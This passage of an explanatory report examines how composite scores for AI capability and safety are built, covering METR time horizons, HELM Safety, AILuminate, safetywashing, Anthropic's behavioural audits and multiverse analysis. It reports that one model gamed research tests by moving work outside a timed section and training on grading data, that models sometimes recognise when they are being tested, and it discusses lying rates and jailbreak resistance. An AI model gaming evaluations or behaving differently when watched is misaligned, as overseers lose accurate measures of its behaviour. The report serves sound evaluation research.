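Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, did not enter the slope calculation because it did not beat the record. Anthropic reported that it was only about 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Counting only record-setting models is reasonable for measuring the best available model, but it means the series can show a jump immediately and a return to trend only after another model sets a record. Anthropic still included an AECI trajectory in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

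### Whether AI caused the bend

A slope ratio measures how much faster scores rose and says nothing about the cause. Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research:

- **Human research explains the gains it could identify.** Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. The card calls this the most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are sensitive.
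- **The slope describes the past.** Earlier models could have helped to build Mythos Preview, but its own effect on research would appear only in its successors.
- **More productive staff do not speed up progress proportionately.** In a survey, technical staff put their gain from Mythos Preview at about 4 times, compared with working without AI. Research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled.
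- **Early claims of major discoveries shrank.** When Anthropic followed up on reports that the model had made a large research contribution by itself, the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought.

The second reason holds for Mythos Preview, but it doesn't rule out earlier models as the cause of the bend. The third assumes a particular relationship between research output and progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40 times rather than 4. If progress grows as a constant power e of output, then 40^e = 2, so e is about 0.19. An uplift of 4 times would then speed up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If e were 0.5, the same uplift would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on e, and people's estimates of their own productivity add uncertainty.

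Another possible cause of the jump is computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount for Mythos Preview, in which case the jump could be temporary. Anthropic based its decision mainly on extensive daily use rather than on the index. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing research staff.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

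METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and gives each a length based on how long it takes a skilled person. A model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits this curve separately for each model:

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

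h_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model's 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If two models both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the first has a β of 0.6 and the second a β of 1, their 80% horizons are about 1.2 hours and 3 hours. A long 50% horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do long tasks reliably.

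The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It would count as 16 if all tasks had equal weight, or as one if all families did. This choice matters little, since METR found that removing the family weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

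Scoring each attempt as a success or a failure also requires a rule for cheating. In Anthropic's research tests, Mythos Preview moved work outside the timed part of one task and, in another, trained a forecasting model on the data used to grade it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, with four honest successes, two honest failures and two successes by cheating. Its success rate is 75% if cheating counts as success, 67% if the evaluator excludes the two cheating attempts and 50% if cheating counts as failure. If the model cheats on many of the longest tasks, the choice of rule can greatly change its time horizon.

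### How modelling choices move one result

In March 2026, METR analysed how much its results depended on such choices, after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting procedure. A penalty had made the curves too flat, and correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to determine the far end of the curve for such a strong model.

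The result also depends on very easy tasks, because METR's curve gives strong models a near-100% chance of success on them. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts against the fit ten times as much as a failure on one with a predicted 50% chance (−ln 0.001 = 6.9, compared with −ln 0.5 = 0.69). A few failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

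METR tried other curves that are less sensitive to easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. The version with a single slope for all models predicted held-out tasks best. The table compares it with some of the other changes. Its figure in the table is back-calculated from METR's noise-adjusted result.

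| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Using only private tasks removes about 15% of the suite but lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. The drop comes almost entirely from removing RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them, and its score on one rose from 0% to 100%. Models could have seen public tasks during training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimization tasks elsewhere. METR therefore interprets the drop as showing how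 much a few tasks can affect the horizon estimate.

The noise adjustment corrects for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain and cannot rule out any correction from 0% to 60%. Capping task lengths at eight hours cut recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

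METR responds that reasonable choices generally keep results within its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of 2 in each direction. It calculates the intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The private-task result supports that view. But most of the changes METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so they look more like a shared bias than random error. The effects of several choices can also add up. An interval of typical width around 12 hours would extend down to 6 hours, so the combined result of 5 hours 20 minutes would fall just outside it.

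These choices affect the level of a horizon more than the long-run trend. Suppose horizons doubled every four months for two years, a 64-fold rise. If a better analysis cut only the final horizon by 35%, the rise would still be about 42-fold, and the doubling time would change only from 4.0 to 4.5 months. Over a single four-month period, the same correction would turn a doubling into a 30% gain and raise the doubling time to almost 11 months. Claims about a recent acceleration are much more sensitive to these choices than claims about progress over several years.

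### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible rising curve f that all the models share:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α_j − β f(log₂ t)

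Here P is the chance of success and α_j is the ability of model j. If f is a straight line, this is the same as METR's version with a shared slope.

The estimated f is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A model can therefore move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with a small gain in ability, whereas moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same size on METR's chart.

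Nguyen and Fithian compared the flexible models with the straight-line version on tasks left out of the fitting, and the flexible models had better average scores on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals, an exception to METR's claim that reasonable choices stay inside them. For the strongest AI models, the two approaches gave almost the same curves, so this correction does not remove the recent growth.

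Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α_j without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996) more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its tasks even where its figures in minutes are unreliable.

They see no reason to assume that the relation will stay nearly linear for tasks longer than those in the current suite. If difficulty levels off again, a small gain in ability could lengthen the horizon from days to weeks. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could seem to stall while models continue to improve.

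## Composite scores for AI safety

Researchers agree that a higher capability score means a model can do more, but they disagree about what a safety score should cover. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) combines five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. AILuminate, from the non-profit MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, including privacy and defamation, but leaves out bias. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a commercial platform that turns a written safety policy into test prompts, so each customer can define safety differently.

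Even with agreed categories, an average can mislead, because one rare failure may do more harm than many minor ones. A developer also has a conflict of interest when it builds the score that helps decide whether its own model is safe enough to release.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose models P and Q take the same number of tests in each of four hazard categories, with these pass rates:

| Model | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Mean | Worst category | Mean without category 4 |
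|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99% | 99% | 99% | 60% | 89.25% | 60% | 99% |
| Q | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

P leads by 1.25 points on the mean, but Q leads by 28 points on category 4, the worst category. Dropping that category hides P's weakness and widens its lead on the mean to 11 points. A small change in weights can reverse the ranking, since raising category 4's weight from an equal share of 25% to just over 28% puts Q ahead.

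Which rule is better depends on how harm occurs and how severe it is. If ordinary users run into all four categories equally often, P fails less often than Q (10.75% against 12%). But someone who wants harmful help will look for the category that works. With three independent attempts in category 4, that person would succeed 78% of the time with P and 32% with Q. If a failure in category 4 does ten times as much harm as a failure elsewhere, P causes about 2.6 times as much harm as Q over the full set of tests.

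A worst-category rule uses only the lowest result, so a model that passed only 60% of tests in every category would tie with P. The rule also penalizes models tested in more categories, because at least one category is more likely to have a low result by chance. With 100 tests per category, Q's lowest observed pass rate would average about 85% over four categories and 83% over 12, even though its true rate is 88% in every category.

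Published scores show the same conflict between averages and weak parts. The table's HELM Safety results come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The last column comes from the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), which lists results on AIR-Bench, another Stanford safety composite.

| Model | HELM Safety mean | HarmBench only | Mean of the other four parts | AIR-Bench mean |
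|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Grok-4 has a mean of 0.84 despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses requests for help with things like cybercrime and chemical weapons. HarmBench has 20% of the weight but accounts for 82% of the variance in the mean across these six models. Without it, all six would score between 0.95 and 0.98.

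HELM Safety and AIR-Bench rank the six models almost identically, but a regulator who set a pass mark of 0.80 would pass all six on HELM Safety and only two on AIR-Bench. Agreement on rankings is therefore weak support for an absolute threshold.

Dropping one category can also reverse the order at the top. On AIR-Bench, GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.93 to 0.90. Without the category for system and operational risks, Claude would lead by 0.93 to 0.91. The published results include all four categories, so this example only shows what choosing categories selectively could do.

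### Safetywashing

A safety score can rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this is likely to happen. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. For example, a developer could train a larger model, find that it makes fewer factual errors and advertise the result as safety research.

Their method has four steps:

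1. Run 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and standardize the scores.
2. Use the first principal component, which held 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score.
3. Reverse the safety scores where necessary, so that higher always means safer.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

They treated a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

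| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
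| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They found similar patterns with the computing power used for training.

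Some of the verdicts depend on choices within the study, such as the scoring formula. Calibration tests measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and two standard measures led to opposite verdicts on MMLU. The correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, so a model can improve it just by getting more answers right. Similarly, for written answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation with capability was 0.33 when only truthfulness counted and 0.73 when answers also had to be informative.

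The type of model matters too. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models and reported that the results generally changed little. But the correlation for IFEval, a test of following instructions, was 0.17 in base models and 0.58 in chat models. For Toxigen, a test involving toxic language, it was 0.56 in base models and 0.31 in chat models. Both benchmarks therefore cross the 0.40 cut-off when the type of model changes.

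That cut-off is also uncertain with so few models. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.69. Eight belong to the Qwen-1.5 family, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a high correlation with MMLU that mostly disappeared as it added more models.

A composite can also pass the correlation check without measuring anything separate from capability. Suppose one part correlates with capability at 0.8 and another at −0.8. If they are standardized and otherwise unrelated, their average has zero correlation with capability, although capability explains 64% of the variance in each. Averaging ETHICS with WMDP could have roughly this effect. Anyone checking a safety composite therefore needs the correlation for each part as well as for the total. The same applies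 to the safety index on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. Most of Ren's team worked at the center.

A high correlation also doesn't mean the safety property is unimportant. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, a customer who cares about misconceptions has a good reason to choose a larger model. The correlation matters more for research, because it suggests that the problem will shrink as models grow, even if no one works on it. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

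Ren and colleagues' closest example of real misuse involves BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, while others include it. Questions that include it mainly test reading, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented these scores as a safety measure. This is evidence of a misleading label, though it does not show that the company chose the measure after seeing its results. HELM Safety also includes BBQ accuracy, so its mean may partly reflect capability, depending on the mix of questions.

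### AILuminate and HELM Safety

The two composites differ in almost every construction choice:

| Choice | AILuminate v1.0 | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 12 hazards | 5 existing benchmarks |
| Prompts | 1,000 per hazard, kept secret for official tests | Taken from existing benchmarks of different sizes |
| Weights | Equal for every prompt, and so for every hazard | Equal for every benchmark |
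| Scoring | Each answer is safe or unsafe | Some parts allow ratings in between |
| Grader | A secret group of language models | An automated safety classifier for most parts |
| Result | Five grades, overall and for each hazard | A mean from 0 to 1 |

*AILuminate* (2025) gives the grading formula. S is the percentage of unsafe answers, and the relative score divides it by the percentage for a reference system:

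S* = S / S_ref

A system is Very Good if S* is at most 0.5, Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair if it is at least 1.5 but below 3, and Poor if it is 3 or higher. Excellent is an absolute standard that allows at most 0.1% unsafe answers, or 12 out of 12,000.

The overall grade is essentially an average, so it can hide a weak category. If the reference system gives unsafe answers to 8% of prompts in every category, P has an S* of 1.34 and gets a Good, while Q has an S* of 1.5 and gets a Fair. P's grades by category would be three Very Goods and a Poor. MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard along with the overall grade, so readers of the full results would see the Poor.

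The reference also changes over time. MLCommons sets it to the higher of the percentages of unsafe answers from the two safest systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. If better small models reduced the reference from 8% to 6%, P's S* would rise to 1.79 and its grade would drop to Fair, even though its answers had not changed. MLCommons reasonably wants the standard to rise over time, but this makes grades from different dates not directly comparable. Its rules require developers to state the benchmark version and to describe results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

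*AILuminate* identifies the grader as the largest source of error. MLCommons designed the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. If it flagged even 0.2% of safe answers, a perfectly safe system could not expect an Excellent. Dividing a system's unsafe rate by the reference's reduces the problem because the same grader judges both, but the false flags still make the two systems look more alike. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and the reference 4%. The true S* is 0.25, or Very Good. If the grader also flags 3% of safe answers, S* rises to 0.58 and the grade falls to Good.

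MLCommons keeps the grader's details secret because a developer could otherwise use the grader to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score. This secrecy means outsiders cannot fully check the grading. Using several models as graders reduces the risk that one scores its own developer's systems too highly.

HELM Safety weights its benchmarks equally, so a prompt in a small benchmark counts more than a prompt in a large one. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists 100 prompts for that benchmark, and Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995. Each SimpleSafetyTests prompt therefore counts about ten times as much as each Anthropic Red Team prompt.

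An evaluation can also keep a benchmark's name but change the test. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM Safety gives models HarmBench's harmful requests directly, while the original uses 16 attack methods to deliver them. HELM's version mainly measures whether a model refuses plain requests, so a high score is not evidence that the model resists determined attackers.

MLCommons measures resistance to attack in a separate benchmark, which is still a draft. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that all 39 models did worse under attack than on their ordinary safety ratings, but it does not name the models. MLCommons also warns that the grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It is still believable that models do worse under attack, because in a preliminary study described in *AILuminate*, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of an attack from 8% to 78%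 in fewer than five rounds of optimization.

The composites also differ in whether they penalize excessive caution. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a part of HELM Safety that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a model loses points for refusing them. AILuminate's formula counts only unsafe answers, so it would not penalize a system that refused every request, although MLCommons' rules discourage developers from gaming the test this way.

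AILuminate leaves some room for selection. Users of its standard can switch off two hazards, sexual content and specialized advice, when they do not apply. This makes sense for some products, but a company could also do it after seeing a poor grade. MLCommons chose the first systems to test partly by public interest and let sponsors choose to be included. That could affect which companies appear in the results, but not how the formula grades them. Neither provision is evidence that anyone has manipulated a score.

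HELM Safety's component benchmarks may stay the same for too long. Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest as saturated, and systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that Stanford no longer plans to add evaluations to the official leaderboards. The saturated benchmarks remain useful as pass-or-fail checks, but they do little to show which leading model is safest.

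### Anthropic's behavioural audits

AI companies also build safety scores for their own models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an automated behavioural audit of about 2,900 sessions, two for each of about 1,450 scenarios. In each session, an investigator model invented users, instructions and tool results to see how the tested model behaved. A second model scored the transcript out of 10 on several dozen measures, and Anthropic averaged each measure over the sessions.

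The audit's broadest measure, "misaligned behavior", covers both helping people misuse the model and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. The judge scores it directly from a written rubric, rather than by adding up narrower measures such as fraud, sycophancy or help with biological weapons. It therefore has no published weights to check, and the balance between harms depends on the rubric, the judge and the mix of scenarios. For a second overall measure, the judge applies Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

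Averaging makes rare failures hard to see. If 29 of the 2,900 sessions scored nine points worse, the average would rise by only 0.09. The scenario mix also affects the average because the judge scores nearly every transcript on nearly every measure, including measures that have little to do with the transcript's topic. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and recommends using them mainly to compare models.

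Those comparisons require the same procedure for every model. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic used a stronger investigator than before, which it believes made the sessions more realistic. The results were therefore no longer comparable with those for Claude Mythos 5, which was not available for retesting, so Anthropic left Mythos 5 out of the comparison. Anthropic also reported fewer individual evaluations in its alignment assessment of Sonnet 5 than in those of Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning that a less capable model poses more limited risks. Both decisions could help a developer avoid an unfavourable comparison, but they are poor evidence of selective reporting because Anthropic explained them and reported that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than two other Claude models. They also do not show that Anthropic changed the list of audit measures to suit Sonnet 5.

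Anthropic has a clearer conflict of interest, because it wrote the constitution, designed the audit and trained the models that served as investigator and judge. The judge, Claude Mythos Preview, was also one of the models that scored better than Sonnet 5. Comparisons among Claude models remain fair if the judge is equally lenient towards all of them, but not if it gives higher scores to answers like its own. Scoring the same transcripts with judges from several developers would test for this.

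Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions. It found no material misrepresentation, but noted that internal lists of regressions were broader than the draft's summary and that one passage was gentler than the internal version. Anthropic published these criticisms, which helps readers judge the report, but a review by the company's own model does not replace an independent one.

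Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 6% of transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios, which are also the most likely to reveal a rare, severe failure. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit will underestimate these failures, although Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

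An overall honesty score could favour either Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, depending on how it weighted two of Anthropic's other tests. On MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Sonnet 5 lied 3.1% of the time and Mythos 5 lied 8.6%. On AA-Omniscience, a factual quiz scored as correct answers minus incorrect ones, Mythos 5 led by 0.53 to 0.20. The quiz partly measures knowledge, since Mythos 5 answered 73% of questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 47%. Giving the quiz more weight would therefore make the honesty score depend more on capability.

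Even an accurate alignment score does not measure total risk. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but judged that the risk from misalignment, though still very low, was higher than for previous models. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does four times as much harm, the expected harm doubles.

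### A single score or a profile with minimum standards

A single grade helps people make yes-or-no decisions. *AILuminate* gives the examples of releasing, buying or permitting a system, and provides an overall grade for readers without technical training. A fixed formula also makes it harder to advertise only the favourable results, since even a model that became less safe overall would probably improve on some of several dozen measures. The overall score is also more precise. With 12 equal categories, its standard error is about 3.5 times smaller than that of a single category.

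The main argument against a single score is that it lets strength in one area make up for a dangerous weakness in another. A profile with minimum standards prevents this. If a regulator required a pass rate of at least 80% in every category, Q would qualify and P would not. But the result then depends on the minimum chosen, since both models would fail with a minimum of 90% and both would pass with a minimum of 55%.

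Minimum standards also need many tests per category. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 92% in each of 12 categories, and the minimum is 90%. With 100 tests per category, it would meet the standard in all 12 only about 10% of the time. With 1,000, it would do so about 90% of the time. For the most severe hazards, it makes sense to require strong evidence that the true rate is above the minimum, even if some safe systems fail. For milder hazards, a regulator could fail a system only when its result is clearly below the minimum.

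Evaluators can combine the two approaches by applying the minimums first and using an average only to compare the systems that pass. This is better for release decisions because a high average then cannot offset a severe weakness. It works only if the developer cannot change the minimums or the categories after seeing the results. If P's developer could merge all four categories into one, P would pass the 80% standard with a score of 89.25%.

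## Recomputing a score under all defensible choices

Most of the examples so far change one choice at a time, such as a weight, a category or a rule for missing scores. But a ranking that stays the same under each change alone may shift when two are combined. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher recomputes a result under every defensible combination of choices and reports the full spread of results. METR's comparison of alternative curves for its time horizons was a small version of this.

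### The steps

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a guide to current practice across several fields. Applied to a composite score, the steps are:

1. Choose the result to track, such as a treatment effect or a model's rank.
2. List every decision and its defensible options. An option is defensible if reviewers would accept it as the only analysis in a paper. Researchers can find options through a literature review, a panel of experts or independent teams.
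3. Remove combinations that do not work together, and record the reasons.
4. If the aim is to test one specific effect, keep only the versions that are interchangeable for that purpose.
5. Register the list, then compute every version, or a sample if there are too many.
6. Report the spread and the decisions that cause it.

Defensible versions of a score are not always interchangeable. Short and colleagues give the example of a personality score, which researchers have computed in published studies as either the mean of the answers or the first principal component. These methods weight the items differently, so an effect on one score is not quite the same as an effect on the other. A researcher who wants to know why published findings conflict should include both versions, while someone testing an effect on one well-defined score may need to leave one out. Short and colleagues also warn against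 ranking versions by the size of the effect they produce, because biased measurement can make an effect larger.

### Seventy-two versions of one ranking

Suppose four models take four tests, and the developer of model A has not published its score on test 4.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 48% | 62% | unpublished |
| B | 82% | 58% | 66% | 52% |
| C | 96% | 40% | 50% | 64% |
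| D | 70% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The analyst has four decisions to make:

- **Item set (four options).** Tests 1 and 2 always count. The analyst can add test 3, test 4, both or neither.
- **Rescaling (three options).** Percentage points, min-max rescaling or log-odds.
- **Weighting (three options).** Equal weights, double weight for test 1 or double weight for test 2.
- **Missing data (two options).** Average the scores A has, or fill the gap with the other models' mean rescaled score on test 4.

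These choices give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions, and the analyst can compute all of them. A third missing-data rule, counting the unpublished score as zero, would add 24 versions instead of 36, because log-odds are undefined at zero.

The table shows how many of the 72 versions put each model in each place.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 46 | 15 | 0 | 2.06 |
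| B | 29 | 17 | 26 | 0 | 1.96 |
| C | 32 | 9 | 31 | 0 | 1.99 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 4.00 |

C leads in 44% of versions, B in 40% and A in 15%. All three also come third in some versions. C does so almost as often as it comes first, so publishing only the share of first places would be misleading.

A, B and C beat D in every version, because D has the lowest score on every test. The order of the other three pairs changes between versions. B beats A in 41 versions, A beats C in 37 and C beats B in 38. These majorities form a cycle, as the majorities across Zhang and Hardt's nine tests did, so counting versions cannot show which model is best. The analyst can report that D is last and that the order of the other three depends on how the score is built.

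### Finding the decisions that matter

The simplest check compares the results under each option. C leads in 20 of the 24 versions that use log-odds, but in only 5 of the 24 that use percentage points and 7 of the 24 that use min-max rescaling. Log-odds help C on test 1 because log-odds treat the gap between A's 90% and C's 96% as about equal to a gap between 48% and 71%.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, a method used for composite indicators such as national development indices, puts a number on each decision's influence. If Y is the result and X_i is the option chosen for decision i, the two main measures are

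S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

T_i = E[Var(Y | all decisions except i)] / Var(Y)

S_i, the main effect, is the share of the variance that comes from changing decision i alone, averaged over the other decisions. T_i, the total effect, also includes decision i's interactions with the others. In the example, let Y be 1 if C leads and 0 otherwise, with all 72 versions weighted equally.

| Decision | Main effect | Total effect |
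|---|---|---|
| Item set | 12.5% | 45% |
| Rescaling | 31% | 56% |
| Weighting | 17% | 45% |
| Missing data | 3% | 17% |

Rescaling has the largest main effect and the largest total effect. The missing-data rule seems almost irrelevant by itself, but its total effect is six times its main effect, because the rule matters only when the score includes test 4 and the models are close. The main effects add up to 63% of the variance. The remaining 37% comes from combinations of choices, which changing one choice at a time could miss. The total effects add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every choice involved.

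A specification curve charts the same kind of information. The analyst plots every version's result in order of size, often with confidence intervals, and marks below each point which options produced it. The versions need a common unit, so in the example a curve of A's lead over B could use only the 24 versions in percentage points, where the lead runs from −4.7 to 7.5 points. The four largest leads come from versions that include test 4 and average only A's published scores, so the marks below the curve would show that A's best results depend on leaving out its unpublished score.

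Short and colleagues describe a way to test the whole curve in studies that estimate an effect. The researcher checks, for example, whether the median effect is further from zero than expected if the true effect were zero in every version. Rohrer and colleagues note an objection that this null hypothesis may not match how researchers interpret their findings.

A published result can depend on many decisions at once. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a study Cassee had co-written on how automated testing affects code review. Nine decisions gave 3,072 versions of the analysis, and only six reproduced the published findings. Each decision could change the outcome. Cassee and Feldt deliberately picked a method that leaves many choices open, so their study does not show how fragile software research is in general.

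### Uncertainty from choices and from sampling

The spread across versions is separate from sampling error. In the version that uses only tests 1 and 2, equal weights and percentage points, B leads A by 1 point. If each test has 500 questions and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for that lead is about −2.7 to 4.7 points. With 50,000 questions per test and the same scores, the interval would shrink to about 0.6 to 1.4 points, but the spread across the 24 versions in percentage points would stay the same. A report therefore needs to give both the interval within each version and the spread across versions.

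The two kinds of uncertainty also need different interpretations. A confidence interval is based on a model of repeated sampling, but the versions are not a random sample from a population. Short and colleagues therefore warn against treating the most common result as the most likely to be correct. For example, C's lead in 44% of versions does not mean that C has a 44% chance of being the best model.

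The count also depends on duplicates. Without test 4, the two missing-data rules give identical scores, so the 72 versions contain only 54 distinct ones. Counting each distinct version once changes C's share of first places only slightly, to 46%. But an analyst could make any result look robust by adding many near-identical versions. Short and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting how similar the versions are.

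### What selection could have done to 294 studies

In *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) tested how much room ordinary psychology experiments leave for selective reporting. They used data from ten Registered Replication Reports, in which many laboratories repeat one experiment under a plan fixed in advance. The data covered 211 samples, 34,357 participants and 14 outcome variables, which gave 294 studies when each outcome in each laboratory was counted separately.

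Olsson-Collentine and colleagues examined what the laboratories could have reported without a fixed plan. They varied how to treat missing answers and whom to exclude, for example by age or as outliers. They also varied the outcome scale. A simulated researcher could keep every item or drop the one or two that correlated least with the rest, then compute an average, a sum or a principal component score. Each study had thousands of possible versions, and some had more than a million.

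For outcomes measured as a difference between group means, the standardized effects from one study typically had a standard deviation of 0.11 across versions. By comparison, the sampling error of an experiment with 90 participants is about 0.21. In one laboratory, the highest and lowest effects were 1.27 apart. The method of computing the composite was the most influential of the common decisions for these outcomes, and removing the principal component option reduced the overall spread.

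Larger samples did not reliably have a smaller spread. The decision that mattered most also differed between laboratories that had followed the same plan. In one experiment on self-control, the outlier rule mattered most in one laboratory and the accuracy cut-off mattered most in another. A multiverse analysis of one sample may therefore identify a decision that has little effect in another sample.

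Olsson-Collentine and colleagues then simulated researchers who reported only favourable versions, and combined the results in a meta-analysis for each outcome. When each laboratory reported its most significant result in the predicted direction, the average effect rose by 0.10 to 0.48 for differences between means. When laboratories chose versions at random, the averages barely changed, because the differences between versions mostly cancelled out. Standard corrections for publication bias did not remove the inflation.

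The largest increase, from −0.03 to 0.45, came from an experiment on cooperation under time pressure. The most influential decision in that experiment was whether to exclude people who had not kept to the time limit. This exclusion happens after random assignment and can make the groups differ, so it is hard to defend as an arbitrary choice. This increase of 0.48 is better read as a worst case than as a typical bias.

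In 205 of the 294 studies (70%), no version gave a significant effect in the predicted direction. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues suggest that turning a null result into a significant one may be harder than many people expect. But at least one version did give such an effect in the other 30%, far above the 2.5% expected from a single test when there is no effect. Excluding two projects that probably studied a real effect, the share is 31%. Selecting among versions would therefore fail to produce a significant result in most studies, but would still produce many false positives across a field.

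### AI agents as analysts

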